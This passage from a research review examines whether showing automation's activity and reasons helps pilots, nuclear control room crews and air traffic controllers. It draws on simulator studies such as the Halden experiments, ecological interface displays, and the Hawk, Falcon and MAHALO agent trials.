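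In the first of four cases, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight east from Portland. All 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 accepted the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed further from the storm. Four of the sketchers also worked out a route to the south for comparison, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

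Layton and colleagues traced this difference to the way the pilots worked. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose them one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the storm and saw how close the route passed to it. They then began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots with a ready-made route tended to look at it on the national map and conclude that it was fine. All of these routes were reasonable, so in this case the reduced search did no harm.

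Sketching also had disadvantages. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers chose a southern route into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the map of winds. All but one of the other 20 pilots went north.

The third case exposed a weakness in the computer, which treated weather forecasts as certain. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion chose the route, as did three of the ten who could ask for one and one of the ten sketchers. Layton and colleagues stress the 40% in the first group as a warning to designers, but with only ten pilots in each group, chance could easily produce a difference between four and one.

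Before choosing, nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion also worked out a different kind of route, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them then rejected a western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, and accepted the computer's eastern route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. In the first case the computer's route had narrowed the search, but here pilots considered alternatives and still ended up with the computer's suggestion by default.

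Knowing the computer's reason might not have helped these pilots. The computer chose the eastern route because it avoided all the turbulence and precipitation in the forecast. That explanation would have been accurate, but it would probably have made the route more attractive. The pilots needed to know about the computer's limits rather than its reasons, specifically that it had not accounted for the forecast's uncertainty.

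Layton and colleagues proposed showing pilots the best route on each side of a storm to make them compare the two. They recognised that pilots might then consider only those two routes.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots making diversion decisions. They compared recommendations with "continuous support", which helps pilots reason forward from the situation to a decision instead of backward from a recommended one. According to *Beyond Recommendations*, continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system. Pilots decided faster when it was combined with recommendations, although disruptions could undo the forward reasoning. The pilots' comments suggested that designers should concentrate on helping them gather information quickly. This is evidence for giving pilots better information about their options, which may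 reduce the need for the automation to justify a choice.

### Visible automation, poor information

Layton's pilots could see the storms on the map, but missing or poor information may be harder for pilots to notice. In *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation*, Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues (2017) studied systems that collect, process and present information to the crew, not systems that fly the aircraft. They varied the quality of the information and how much pilots could see of the automation's state and output.

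Pilots had difficulty detecting poor information even when the automation was highly visible. When information was missing and they reported a high workload, they tended to choose the plan at the top of the automation's list even though it was not the best. *Evaluation of Information Quality and Automation Visibility in Information Automation*, an earlier account of the evaluation with air transport pilots, adds that they did this when they failed to compensate for the problem.

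More worryingly, although poor information rightly lowered pilots' trust in the automation, greater visibility raised it again. This extra trust is misplaced if visibility does not help pilots find the fault. Dorneich and colleagues also warned designers to weigh additional information against the time and attention it takes to process. Their experiment tested the visibility of the automation in general, so it does not show that giving a specific reason would also have failed. But as with MCAS, a reason based on the same poor information would probably not have revealed the problem.

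### Trust in a system that leaves no time for reasons

Some cockpit automation, like electronic stability control in cars, acts too fast for an explanation to help. When the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) detects that a fighter is about to hit the ground, it temporarily takes control and flies a recovery manoeuvre. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the Air Force introduced the system in September 2014 after decades of development. Nhut Tan Ho, who also worked on the flight planner experiment, led a study of trust in the system from 2012 to 2014.

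Test pilots' trust depended largely on how the system behaved. They wanted it to avoid needless interventions and to pull up the way they would have. Training that demonstrated its reliability also helped. A later online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots linked their trust in the system to their own characteristics, the situation and what they had learned about the technology.

This research shows that pilots can come to trust automation through experience and training, but it cannot show whether explanations help, because it did not compare displays. Trust built this way makes sense for Auto-GCAS, because the purpose of an intervention is obvious. But when a pilot is choosing between airports, the right choice varies from flight to flight, and the automation's good record does not show whether today's recommendation is sound.

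### A small body of evidence

Reviews of transparency research contain little about airliners. Only two of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed were in civil aviation, while nine were military and mainly concerned uncrewed aircraft or support for ground troops. The individual experiments are also small. Feary and colleagues split 27 pilots into three groups and acknowledged that this gave them little statistical power. In the flight planner experiment, each of the 12 pilots used every version, which makes better use of a small sample, but they were doing a ground job that does not yet exist.

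Design advice is nevertheless quite definite. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, recommends that automation explain its actions clearly to pilots, particularly when it takes or gives up control. The review supports this recommendation with general work on automation from 1978 and 1997, not with experiments that compared displays with and without reasons. The advice is plausible, since a pilot who suddenly has to take over needs to know what has changed.

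## Do control room operators work better when automation shows its activity and reasons?

A nuclear control room crew spends much of its shift watching a process that automation keeps steady. Typically one operator looks after the reactor and another the turbines and the condenser, where used steam turns back into water. They start and shut down equipment, watch for readings that drift and respond to alarms, usually using written procedures.

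Much of the automation that control room operators work with consists of small devices that each do one job. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list five kinds. Interlocks block actions when they would be unsafe. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections do the same for safety-critical values. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

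These devices can confuse an operator even when they work correctly. Suppose she tries to start a pump and nothing happens. The pump may have failed and need repair, or an interlock may be blocking it because a valve on the inlet side is closed, in which case someone only needs to open the valve. A display that shows only that the pump is off does not help her tell which has happened. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) recommends displays that help operators tell whether a fault lies in the automation or in the systems it is connected to.

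*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on whether showing this kind of activity helps. Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant instead of one system. Only four of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used participants with expertise in the task, and this paper was the only one from nuclear power.

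### Showing what single devices are doing

In Experiments 1 and 2, the crews ran the plant themselves and dealt with minor and major upsets. The experimenters compared traditional displays with transparent ones, which showed the activity of component-level automation (controllers, interlocks and other single devices) next to the component concerned. The transparent version also had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave visual and spoken messages about what the automation was doing. With a display like this, the operator in the pump example could see beside the pump that the interlock was blocking it.

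According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews using the transparent displays responded faster to both minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. The crews also rated the tasks as less complex, which the reviewers count as lower mental workload. For single devices, showing more information seems to have reduced the operators' work. A likely reason is that they no longer had to infer from pressures and flows what the devices had done.

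The spoken messages are the closest test of explanation in the strict sense. In Experiment 1, they reported which equipment had failed but not why, and operators rated their situation awareness no higher than with the traditional displays. In Experiment 2, operators rated their situation awareness higher when the messages also gave the cause than when they reported only the failure or when there were no spoken messages.

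This is encouraging, but the ratings came from SART, so operators who found the work less complex could have scored higher without knowing any more. The review also attributes the faster responses and better detection to the transparent displays as a whole, so those gains do not show whether hearing the cause helped operators act. The messages explained equipment failures, and to deal with a failed pump, an operator needs to know why it failed, whether or not the reason also explains something the automation did.

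An earlier paper, *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002), suggests that the benefit depends on how well the interface is designed. It describes two experiments by the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, in which licensed operators in a full-scale simulator handled two types of automation malfunction. One interface showed the automatic system's activity explicitly through graphics and verbal feedback, while the other left operators to infer it. The first experiment showed that the interface needed specific changes but found no clear effect on how well operators and automation performed together, whereas the second experiment did find a clear effect.

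These are probably the experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson later reported as Experiments 1 and 2, because the descriptions match so closely. If so, the two papers should not be counted as separate evidence. The support from Experiment 1 would also be weaker than the later paper's abstract implies, since that abstract presents both experiments as validating transparency for single devices.

### Showing what a plant-wide agent is doing

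Experiment 3 took place in 2009 at the Halden simulator laboratory and tested agent-type automation, which carries out whole procedures across the plant. According to IFE, the institute that runs the laboratory, professional crews operate simulated plants there while researchers control the scenarios and observe. The agent took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power while doing basic monitoring for deviations. The crews monitored the agent and stepped in when a system failure interrupted it. They had no experience with automation that controlled an entire plant.

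With the ordinary displays, crews had to work out how the start-up was going from process readings. The transparent version kept those displays and added two that showed the part of the sequence the agent was carrying out, any alerts, the actions still to come, and what the agent had done so far.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Single devices, such as controllers and interlocks | One agent that ran the start-up |
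| The crew's job | Operate the plant and respond to upsets | Monitor the agent and step in when needed |
| Where the added information appeared | Beside the components, on separate displays and in messages | On two separate displays |
| Situation awareness | Higher in Experiment 2 when messages gave the cause; no change in Experiment 1 | No change |
| Workload | Tasks rated less complex | No change |
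| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Goals achieved | More | No change |
| Process deviations detected | More | Fewer |

The drop in detected deviations is the most worrying result, because people watch an automated start-up largely to notice trouble. Crews with the agent displays also checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency brings the expected benefits for single devices, but that designers should be cautious about extending it to agents.

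*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists the nuclear study, without this caution, among experiments with experts that generally support transparency. That description fits Experiments 1 and 2 but not Experiment 3.

### Why the agent displays did not help

The location of the information may explain why the results differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, operators looking at a pump could see what the automation was doing to it, whereas in Experiment 3 they had to look away from the process to see what the agent was doing. However, performance improved in Experiments 1 and 2 even though the transparent displays also included separate screens for controllers and programs. Separate displays may do harm when they are the only place to find the information, or when they are interesting enough to hold operators' attention.

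Skraaning and colleagues later cited the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, because crews with the agent displays reported no more workload than the others but detected less and checked less. An operator who follows the agent's list of steps may feel no busier than one who watches the temperatures and pressures, but she could miss a stuck valve.

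Reassurance could produce the same pattern. A crew that sees the agent complete one step after another might reasonably conclude that the start-up is going well and needs less checking. Pilots using NASA's experimental flight planner behaved in much this way when it displayed the chance of a successful landing. Eye tracking could help separate the two explanations. Distracted operators should look more at the agent displays and less at the process, while reassured operators might look around less overall. The distinction matters for design because moving the agent's activity onto the process displays might remove the distraction but would do little about unwarranted confidence.

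The crew's job also differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, operators were carrying out tasks, and the activity of an interlock or controller was often relevant to their next action. In Experiment 3, they mostly watched. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the most promising effects of transparency where people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, and they class all three nuclear experiments as supervision. Yet a crew whose agent runs the start-up without interruption is close to only monitoring it, and may have little use for detailed progress reports.

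There may also have been little to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when operators had fallen "out of the loop", losing track of what was happening because automation was doing the work. Experts analysed 17 probable cases for them, and they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. If crews could already follow the start-up from the ordinary displays, the additional ones would have added little useful information. This could explain why performance did not improve, but not why detection got worse.

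Another difference, which has received less attention, is that the agent displays in Experiment 3 do not seem to have given the agent's reasons. As van de Merwe and colleagues describe them, the displays showed steps, alerts and history, which belong mainly to level 1 of the SAT model, plus a list of coming actions. In Experiment 2, by contrast, awareness ratings rose when operators heard why something had failed. Experiment 3 is therefore good evidence that more information about an agent does not necessarily help, but weak evidence against explaining its actions. A message such as "Holding at this pressure until the turbine is warm" might be more useful than a complete list of steps.

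The awareness measures add to the uncertainty. Experiment 3 used the Process Overview Measure, which, as its name suggests, covers the process and not the agent, so crews might have understood the agent better without scoring higher. *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* divides automation awareness into the same three parts as situation awareness, and adds that operators with good awareness should be able to act on the automation when a situation calls for it. The crews in Experiment 3 did not achieve more of their goals with the agent displays, so any better understanding of the agent did not have this practical effect.

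Besides transparency, the 2009 experiment varied staffing across several reactor units, overview displays and scenario complexity. Because so much varied at once and the crews were new to this kind of automation, a modest benefit from transparency could have gone undetected. Crews with months of practice might learn when to check the agent displays and when to ignore them.

The complexity of a real plant cannot alone explain why transparency helped in Experiments 1 and 2 but not in Experiment 3, because all three used a complex plant and licensed crews. Complexity may still matter, since displays about an agent have helped participants in simpler military simulations. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the same two researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning, make a related argument about how much to automate. They point out that only four of the 18 studies in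 an influential meta-analysis used participants other than students, and that findings from simple laboratory tasks have predicted little about complex workplaces.

Jamieson and Skraaning also ask whether designers of highly automated plants should have operators deal with many agents that each control a component or subsystem, or with a single "meta-agent", and whether the automation should communicate with one member of the crew or with everyone. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation. The simulator experiments do not settle the matter, because they tested single devices and a plant-wide agent separately and gave the crews different jobs. The experiments do suggest that the form of communication could matter. Everyone in a control room can hear a spoken message while watching something else, whereas an agent display informs only those who look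 at it.

For a fairer comparison, experimenters could give crews the same start-up with the agent's activity shown either on a separate screen or beside the affected components, and with or without reasons. They could then introduce faults that the agent does not detect. These are the hardest cases for an agent display because it may show every step proceeding normally while something goes wrong in the plant.

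### Showing the process instead of the automation

With ecological interface design, operators can catch such faults without relying on the agent's account. The displays show the physical constraints on a process, such as that water entering a tank must either leave it or raise the level. Operators can use these constraints to work out why something is happening. The approach is meant for problems that operators have to reason through because no familiar procedure fits.

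Conventional control room displays are mostly "mimic" diagrams, which show the layout of pipes, pumps and valves with readings beside them. An operator can find every number on such a diagram and still have to do the arithmetic in her head. An ecological display does the arithmetic and shows the relationship. For water in a condenser, the relationship is:

change in stored water = water flowing in − water flowing out

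Suppose a condenser normally takes in 1,000 kilograms of steam per second and discharges the same amount of water. If a leak starts to drain 20 kilograms per second, a controller can keep the water level steady by adding the same amount from a reserve tank. The level still looks normal, so the leak is the kind of failure that Bainbridge warned automatic control could camouflage.

A mass balance display would show the operator 1,020 kilograms per second coming in, 1,000 going out, and a level that is not rising. Unless a flow meter is wrong, the other 20 kilograms per second must be going somewhere else. She can see a problem without knowing what the controller is doing, and can start looking for a leak before the reserve tank runs low.

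Energy balances in a similar way. In steady operation, the cooling seawater should absorb nearly all the heat that the condensing steam gives up. If the steam gives up 2,000 megawatts and the seawater seems to absorb only 1,600, either an instrument is wrong or heat is building up in the condenser. A second balance can help narrow down the cause, since a faulty flow meter on the water side would upset the mass balance but might leave the energy balance intact.

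In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested displays of this type, including one with panels for mass, energy, heat loss and heat gain. Six licensed crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, came from a plant identical to the simulated one, a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. The results concern only the turbine operators, because the ecological displays covered only their side of the plant.

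Each crew worked with three sets of displays. The "traditional" set was a computerised copy of the plant's original wall panels. The "advanced" set kept the mimic diagrams but added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings. The ecological set replaced the diagrams with the new displays wherever these were available. Alarms looked the same in all three.

The crews could resolve the disturbances in three of the six scenarios by following plant procedures. The other three involved unfamiliar events that no procedure covered. Lau and colleagues divided each scenario at the first alarm so they could assess monitoring separately from the response. Experts wrote the best solution to each scenario in advance. During the simulation, an expert observed what the operators said and did and awarded up to three points for each item in the solution.

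Operators performed markedly better with the ecological displays than with the mimic-based displays when monitoring before the first alarm of an unanticipated event. The choice of display made no difference to performance on the other types of task. The traditional displays used the layout from the operators' own plant, so familiarity should, if anything, have favoured them.

Lau and colleagues had only partly predicted this result. They expected the displays to help most in scenarios without a procedure, because operators would have to solve problems there. The displays did help in those scenarios, but during monitoring rather than during the response, when most of the problem solving presumably took place. The result therefore supports the idea that showing physical constraints helps operators notice trouble, but gives less support to the idea that it helps them work out a solution.

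The sample of six turbine operators was small, though each used all three sets of displays. The expert who scored them watched them work and so presumably knew which displays they were using, which could have influenced the scores. Still, the test was realistic and used professionals, and an earlier study by Jamieson with licensed operators in a petrochemical simulator had corroborated many of the laboratory findings on ecological displays.

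Comparing this result with Experiment 3 suggests that what operators look at matters more than how much information they have. Crews detected fewer deviations when extra displays showed the agent, while turbine operators monitored better when their displays showed the state of the process more clearly. The comparison is loose, because Lau and colleagues did not test an agent and the experiments measured performance differently. But it suggests that designers of automated start-ups should make deviations in the process easy to see before they devote a screen to the agent's progress.

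Ecological displays cannot fully replace information about the automation. The operator whose pump will not start could see from a mass balance that no water is flowing, but she would need the kind of display that helped in Experiments 1 and 2 to see that an interlock is responsible. She also could not see from the balance what an automated agent will do next.

### How much operators can understand

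An operator can understand an interlock completely because it follows a rule short enough to display. Operators may not be able to understand newer automation as fully. Operation and maintenance is the largest cost at many US nuclear plants, and their owners hope automation will reduce it. One proposal is a computerised operator support system, which diagnoses faults and recommends actions but leaves the crew to carry them out. Idaho National Laboratory tried a prototype in two simulator studies with three licensed crews and collected the operators' feedback. Testing with three crews can reveal design problems, but three is too few to show whether giving reasons for recommendations improves operators' decisions.

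Skraaning and colleagues ask how well operators should understand such systems, and propose three degrees of comprehension:

- Full comprehension means that operators have a deep understanding of how the automation works inside. They compare this to a glass box.
- Attainable comprehension means that operators can form a simplified rationale for the decisions of automation that is otherwise opaque. This is a translucent box, which gives a useful but limited view of its contents.
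- Minimal comprehension is what seeing-through design leaves operators with, as in the case of MCAS. This is a black box.

Attainable comprehension comes from research on explainable artificial intelligence, which distinguishes models that people can interpret directly from models that need an explanation afterwards. To explain an opaque model, developers may build a simpler version of it or estimate how much each input affected its output. Developers originally created these methods to understand their own models, not to help operators.

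In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues expected learning systems to enter nuclear plants in forms such as decision aids and smarter alarm systems. They thought the industry might have to give up the most capable automation if it insisted on full comprehension, because more capable systems had so far tended to be harder to understand. They suggested that attainable comprehension might be the form of transparency to develop for these systems.

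The simplified rationale is a reasonable compromise, but its stated purpose is to let operators justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them. Operators also need to recognise when a decision is wrong, and a rationale that leaves out most of the calculation may not show the mistake. The pilots studied by Dorneich and colleagues trusted automation more when they could see more of it, even when its information was poor. A control room adviser with a convincing but incomplete rationale could have the same effect on operators.

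Experiment 3 also shows that comprehension depends on more than the automation's complexity. Crews could in principle follow the start-up agent's fixed procedure step by step, yet displaying the steps did not help. For an opaque adviser, a check that does not rely on the adviser's own explanation may be more useful than a longer explanation. If the adviser diagnosed a faulty level sensor when the condenser was in fact leaking, an operator could compare that diagnosis with the mass balance. The missing 20 kilograms per second would give her a reason to look for a leak, even if she did not know how the adviser had reached its conclusion.

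## What do air traffic controllers need to know to judge a machine's decisions?

Air traffic controllers can check a machine's advice against the traffic on their own radar, much as a control room operator can check a diagnosis against a mass balance. Each controller must keep the aircraft in a block of airspace, called a sector, apart and hand each one to the next controller at an agreed altitude. To do this, she issues clearances, which are instructions to change altitude or heading that pilots must follow. In the UK research below, two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

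Controllers already have software that predicts flight paths and warns of possible conflicts. But Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system then in operation suggested how to resolve a conflict. They work on Project Bluebird, in which the UK air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are developing agents that could do this. In simulation, the agents control traffic themselves.

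### Two agents and the standards of good controlling

One of the agents, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training material. A decision tree applies one set of rules to keep aircraft separated and another to shorten their routes and the time they spend below cruising altitude. Hawk decides only on the next clearance. The other agent, Falcon, works out a complete plan for each aircraft as a series of points and altitudes. Its optimisation algorithm adjusts these plans in search of a set that is safe and gets every aircraft to its agreed exit as efficiently as possible.

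Carvell and colleagues tested both agents on exercises that NATS uses to examine trainees. Instructors watched three half-hour runs by each agent and wrote reports, which a certified assessor used to give overall grades. In January 2025, Falcon passed only in coordination, which here meant meeting the agreed exit conditions, and Hawk did not pass in any category. Instructors still scored Hawk higher for controlling technique, because its solutions looked more like the ones they teach. In August 2025, after its developers had revised the rules, Hawk passed in everything except safety.

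Falcon failed on safety although it never let two aircraft get too close. Trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means issuing clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. If one aircraft has to climb through another's altitude, an optimiser may calculate that they will pass 8 miles apart, which is enough if the prediction holds. A careful controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed, so that a slow climb could do no harm. To judge an agent by this standard, a controller needs to see the assumptions behind its plan as well as the predicted outcome.

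### Picking out the right aircraft

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, later reported the comments controllers made aloud while watching the two agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. They call the findings preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part.

When a controller selected an aircraft, the display marked the "relevant aircraft", the other traffic that limits what the selected one can safely and efficiently do. For Hawk, these are aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. Falcon starts with the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the traffic relevant to it. It then adds the traffic relevant to those aircraft and optimises the whole group's plans together. The display drew Falcon's plans as lines on the radar picture. Hawk has no plan to draw,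 so controllers had to infer from a list of its recent clearances whether it was acting consistently.

Procter and colleagues divide transparency into explainability, which concerns how an agent makes a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why. They used the relevant aircraft to provide explainability and the plans to provide interpretability. These labels can be confusing because most people would call a nearby aircraft the reason for a clearance. In the SAT model, the aircraft would belong to level 2 (reasoning), while a plan belongs mainly to level 1 (goals and actions). The distinction is clearer in two questions that controllers asked: whether the agent had picked out the right aircraft, and whether a competent controller would make the same decision given those aircraft.

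The first question revealed that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups. It had marked a slower aircraft, TomJet, as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the gap was shrinking by one nautical mile every five minutes. "TomJet was never really relevant traffic," one said. The controllers could tell from the marking that Hawk was too cautious, which would have been harder to work out from its clearances alone.

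The second question exposed a different kind of fault. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own route. The controllers saw no need for this and called it "over controlling". Overall, they found Hawk easier to follow. They valued Falcon's complete plans, but one controller said of the display that "it is a lot to interpret".

Seeing how the agents worked often lowered the controllers' opinion of them. Controllers trusted an agent even less when it repeated a mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust even a safe and transparent agent if its work falls short of their professional standards.

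These sessions are good evidence of what controllers look for, but not of how much the displays help. Nobody watched the agents without the displays for comparison, and the controllers did not have to decide in real time whether to step in.

### How controllers check their tools and colleagues

For a companion study, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. Controllers there judge for themselves whether to rely on a tool's output. They know from experience and from colleagues which situations the tool handles badly, they use their understanding of how it works, and they compare it with other tools. They are trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

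Controllers leave more unsaid with a colleague whose style they know well, and take shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster. They are more formal with someone who has only recently qualified, and state their intentions explicitly. This suggests that a controller may need fewer explanations from an automated agent once she knows its habits, provided that those habits stay the same.

Procter and Rouncefield consider an agent that runs the sector while a controller supervises and steps in when she disagrees, and one that recommends clearances to a controller who runs the sector herself. They argue that transparency will be essential in both cases, and cite guidance from the European aviation regulator. The controllers they observed were not working with agents, so the argument is an inference from how those controllers treat people and existing tools.

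Controllers who only supervised an automated agent would also lose practice at controlling traffic, a problem that transparency cannot solve. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, keeping some hands-on work, and training controllers in the agent's methods and limits.

### Advice that matches the controller's own solution

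If controllers judge an automated agent by whether it works as they would, designers could try to make it work that way. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn call this match "strategic conformance", meaning the degree to which the automation's behaviour and apparent reasoning resemble those of the person using it. It might matter because a conflict between aircraft can have several safe solutions, and controllers differ in which they prefer. When two aircraft are crossing at right angles, for example, a controller can send either one behind the other or turn both slightly.

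Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) reported their first experiment, with 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland, in the conference paper *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, and Westin (2017) describes it in detail in *Strategic Conformance*. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenes. They later returned to work with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advice was recordings of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half was recordings of a colleague's different but workable ones. The experimenters rotated the scenes and renamed the exit points so that the controllers would not recognise them.

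When the aid suggested solutions without giving reasons, controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own and agreed with them more. A familiar solution was therefore enough to raise acceptance, though controllers still rejected a quarter of the solutions they had chosen themselves.

To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers and trainees solve the same conflict four times (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). Most were consistent in some general respect, such as always steering one aircraft behind the other. Westin's later analysis of all three groups found less consistency in details such as the exact heading. The Irish controllers may therefore have rejected some recordings because they would have solved the conflict slightly differently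 that day.

Nine of the Swedish participants, all trainees, also took part in a test of whether a more transparent display would change acceptance. Both displays used a diagram around the selected aircraft to show which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The less transparent display showed only the headings to avoid at the current speed, so trainees had to scroll through the other speeds. The more transparent one showed every speed at once. Trainees found it more cluttered but said it made the reasons for a solution easier to understand and reduced their workload. However, their ratings of each scene's difficulty did not differ significantly between the displays, and acceptance was the same with both.

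A study of nine trainees could easily have missed a modest effect. The more transparent display also explained the traffic better but, as Westin and colleagues acknowledge, did not necessarily show why the aid had chosen one safe solution over another.

### Varying both in the MAHALO project

The European MAHALO project varied conformance and transparency together, this time with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers and had usable data from 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, software handled the routine traffic and advised a heading change for one conflict in each of 18 runs.

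The advice matched the controller's own past solutions, matched the group's, or came from an algorithm that did not account for controllers' preferences and was designed to keep aircraft separated with the shortest detour. The simplest display showed the advised heading as a line. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The third added a short text about the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

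The kind of advice had an effect, but the effect was not the same each time. The table shows the target distances between the two aircraft at their closest point under the optimised advice.

| Site and conflict | Optimised advice aimed for | Usually accepted unchanged | Highest agreement | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised | Optimised | No difference |
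| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No clear difference | Depended on the display | Tended to rise as the match got worse |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal | Personal and optimised | No difference |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group | Personal and group | No difference |

The Italian result for conflict A may be only weak evidence against conformance, because the personal advice there may not have been very personal. Westin and colleagues had too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in six past solutions. The Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice. The optimised advice also differed between the sites, coming early with a small detour in Italy and late with a wide margin in Sweden.

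Transparency had no significant overall effect on acceptance, agreement, workload or response time. If anything, acceptance was lower when controllers had more information. Westin and colleagues think this was because controllers could compare the software's margin with the one they preferred. They split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual margins were to the optimised advice. With the fullest display in Italian conflict B, the median change to the margin was zero in the closer half and 2.57 nautical miles in the other half.

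Lower acceptance can be a good result. A controller who normally leaves 7 miles and sees that the software is aiming for 10.5 has good reason to shorten the detour. Westin and colleagues accordingly argue that transparency should help controllers decide whether advice suits the situation, and that designers should not expect it to increase agreement. But the added information mostly showed the margin the software was aiming for, rather than why that margin was best. MAHALO therefore does not show whether justifying the margin would have persuaded the controllers who disagreed.

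### A reason or a recognisable solution

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, concluded from MAHALO that "as long as the system is doing the right thing ..." In their scheme, "the right thing" is advice that matches the controller's preference. Advice can match that preference without being correct, and the experiment measured how controllers responded to the match rather than to correctness. The results are also too mixed to support such a general rule, since personalized advice did not always do best and transparency had no clear overall effect.

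Their narrower recommendations are more convincing. They suggest offering explanations mainly when the controller disagrees with the software or does not understand what it is doing. When time is short, they think a controller will usually want any workable solution, and that knowing the separation it aims for is enough.

It also matters whose solution the advice resembles. In the Irish experiment, the less popular advice was a colleague's solution, and in MAHALO, advice based on the whole group brought no consistent benefit. Yet the controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon appealed to standards they evidently expected any colleague to share. These findings are consistent if controllers largely agree on what makes a solution unacceptable but not on which acceptable solution is best. In the Swedish experiment, seven of the 14 participants consistently steered one aircraft behind the other,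 and four consistently steered it in front.

A controller needs an explanation most when a machine's solution is unfamiliar but might be good. She needs little explanation to accept advice that matches what she would do herself, and none to reject advice that breaks a shared standard. If Falcon sends an aircraft on an odd detour, marking a third aircraft that blocks the obvious route could show her the reason at a glance.

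### When familiar advice goes unchecked

Controllers who rely on recognition may stop checking advice that looks like their own. Westin warns that personalised systems can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. They can also reproduce their users' mistakes. If a controller tends to miss cases where one aircraft is slowly catching up with another, a system trained on her past decisions may miss them too, and its agreement would falsely reassure her.

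A controller and the software can choose the same solution for different reasons. Westin expects a controller who sees her own solution to assume that the software reached it for the same reasons, which is part of why conformance could save effort. But she may send one aircraft behind another because that arrangement needs little monitoring, while the software chose it because it was the shortest route. If she assumes the software shares her reason, she will wrongly expect it to avoid the shortest route when that route needs close monitoring.

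Experienced controllers sometimes accept advice they disagree with. In another part of the Swedish research, five of them accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, and two said afterwards that they had accepted some without agreeing. One said he or she "had no reason to distrust them". This was reasonable, because the experimenters had told participants that the advice would always resolve the conflict. The controllers in Ireland responded faster to familiar advice, but they may have checked it less or had less to work out. Neither experiment included unsafe advice, so neither can show whether familiarity makes controllers miss it.

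Westin and colleagues propose using conformance mainly to introduce a new system. The software would first match the controller's style, then gradually move towards better solutions as she came to trust it. This could overcome initial resistance, but trust she had developed because the advice resembled her own decisions would carry over to advice that no longer did. She might then check the advice least when she could no longer judge it by whether it matched what she would have done.

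Marking the aircraft the software considered could help a controller catch a faulty clearance even when it looks familiar, because she may notice that an important aircraft is unmarked. But she may also look only at the marked aircraft and miss the error. Experimenters could test which is more likely by giving controllers familiar-looking clearances that ignore one important aircraft, and comparing how often they catch the error with and without the markings.

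## Do reasons help operators to reject wrong advice?

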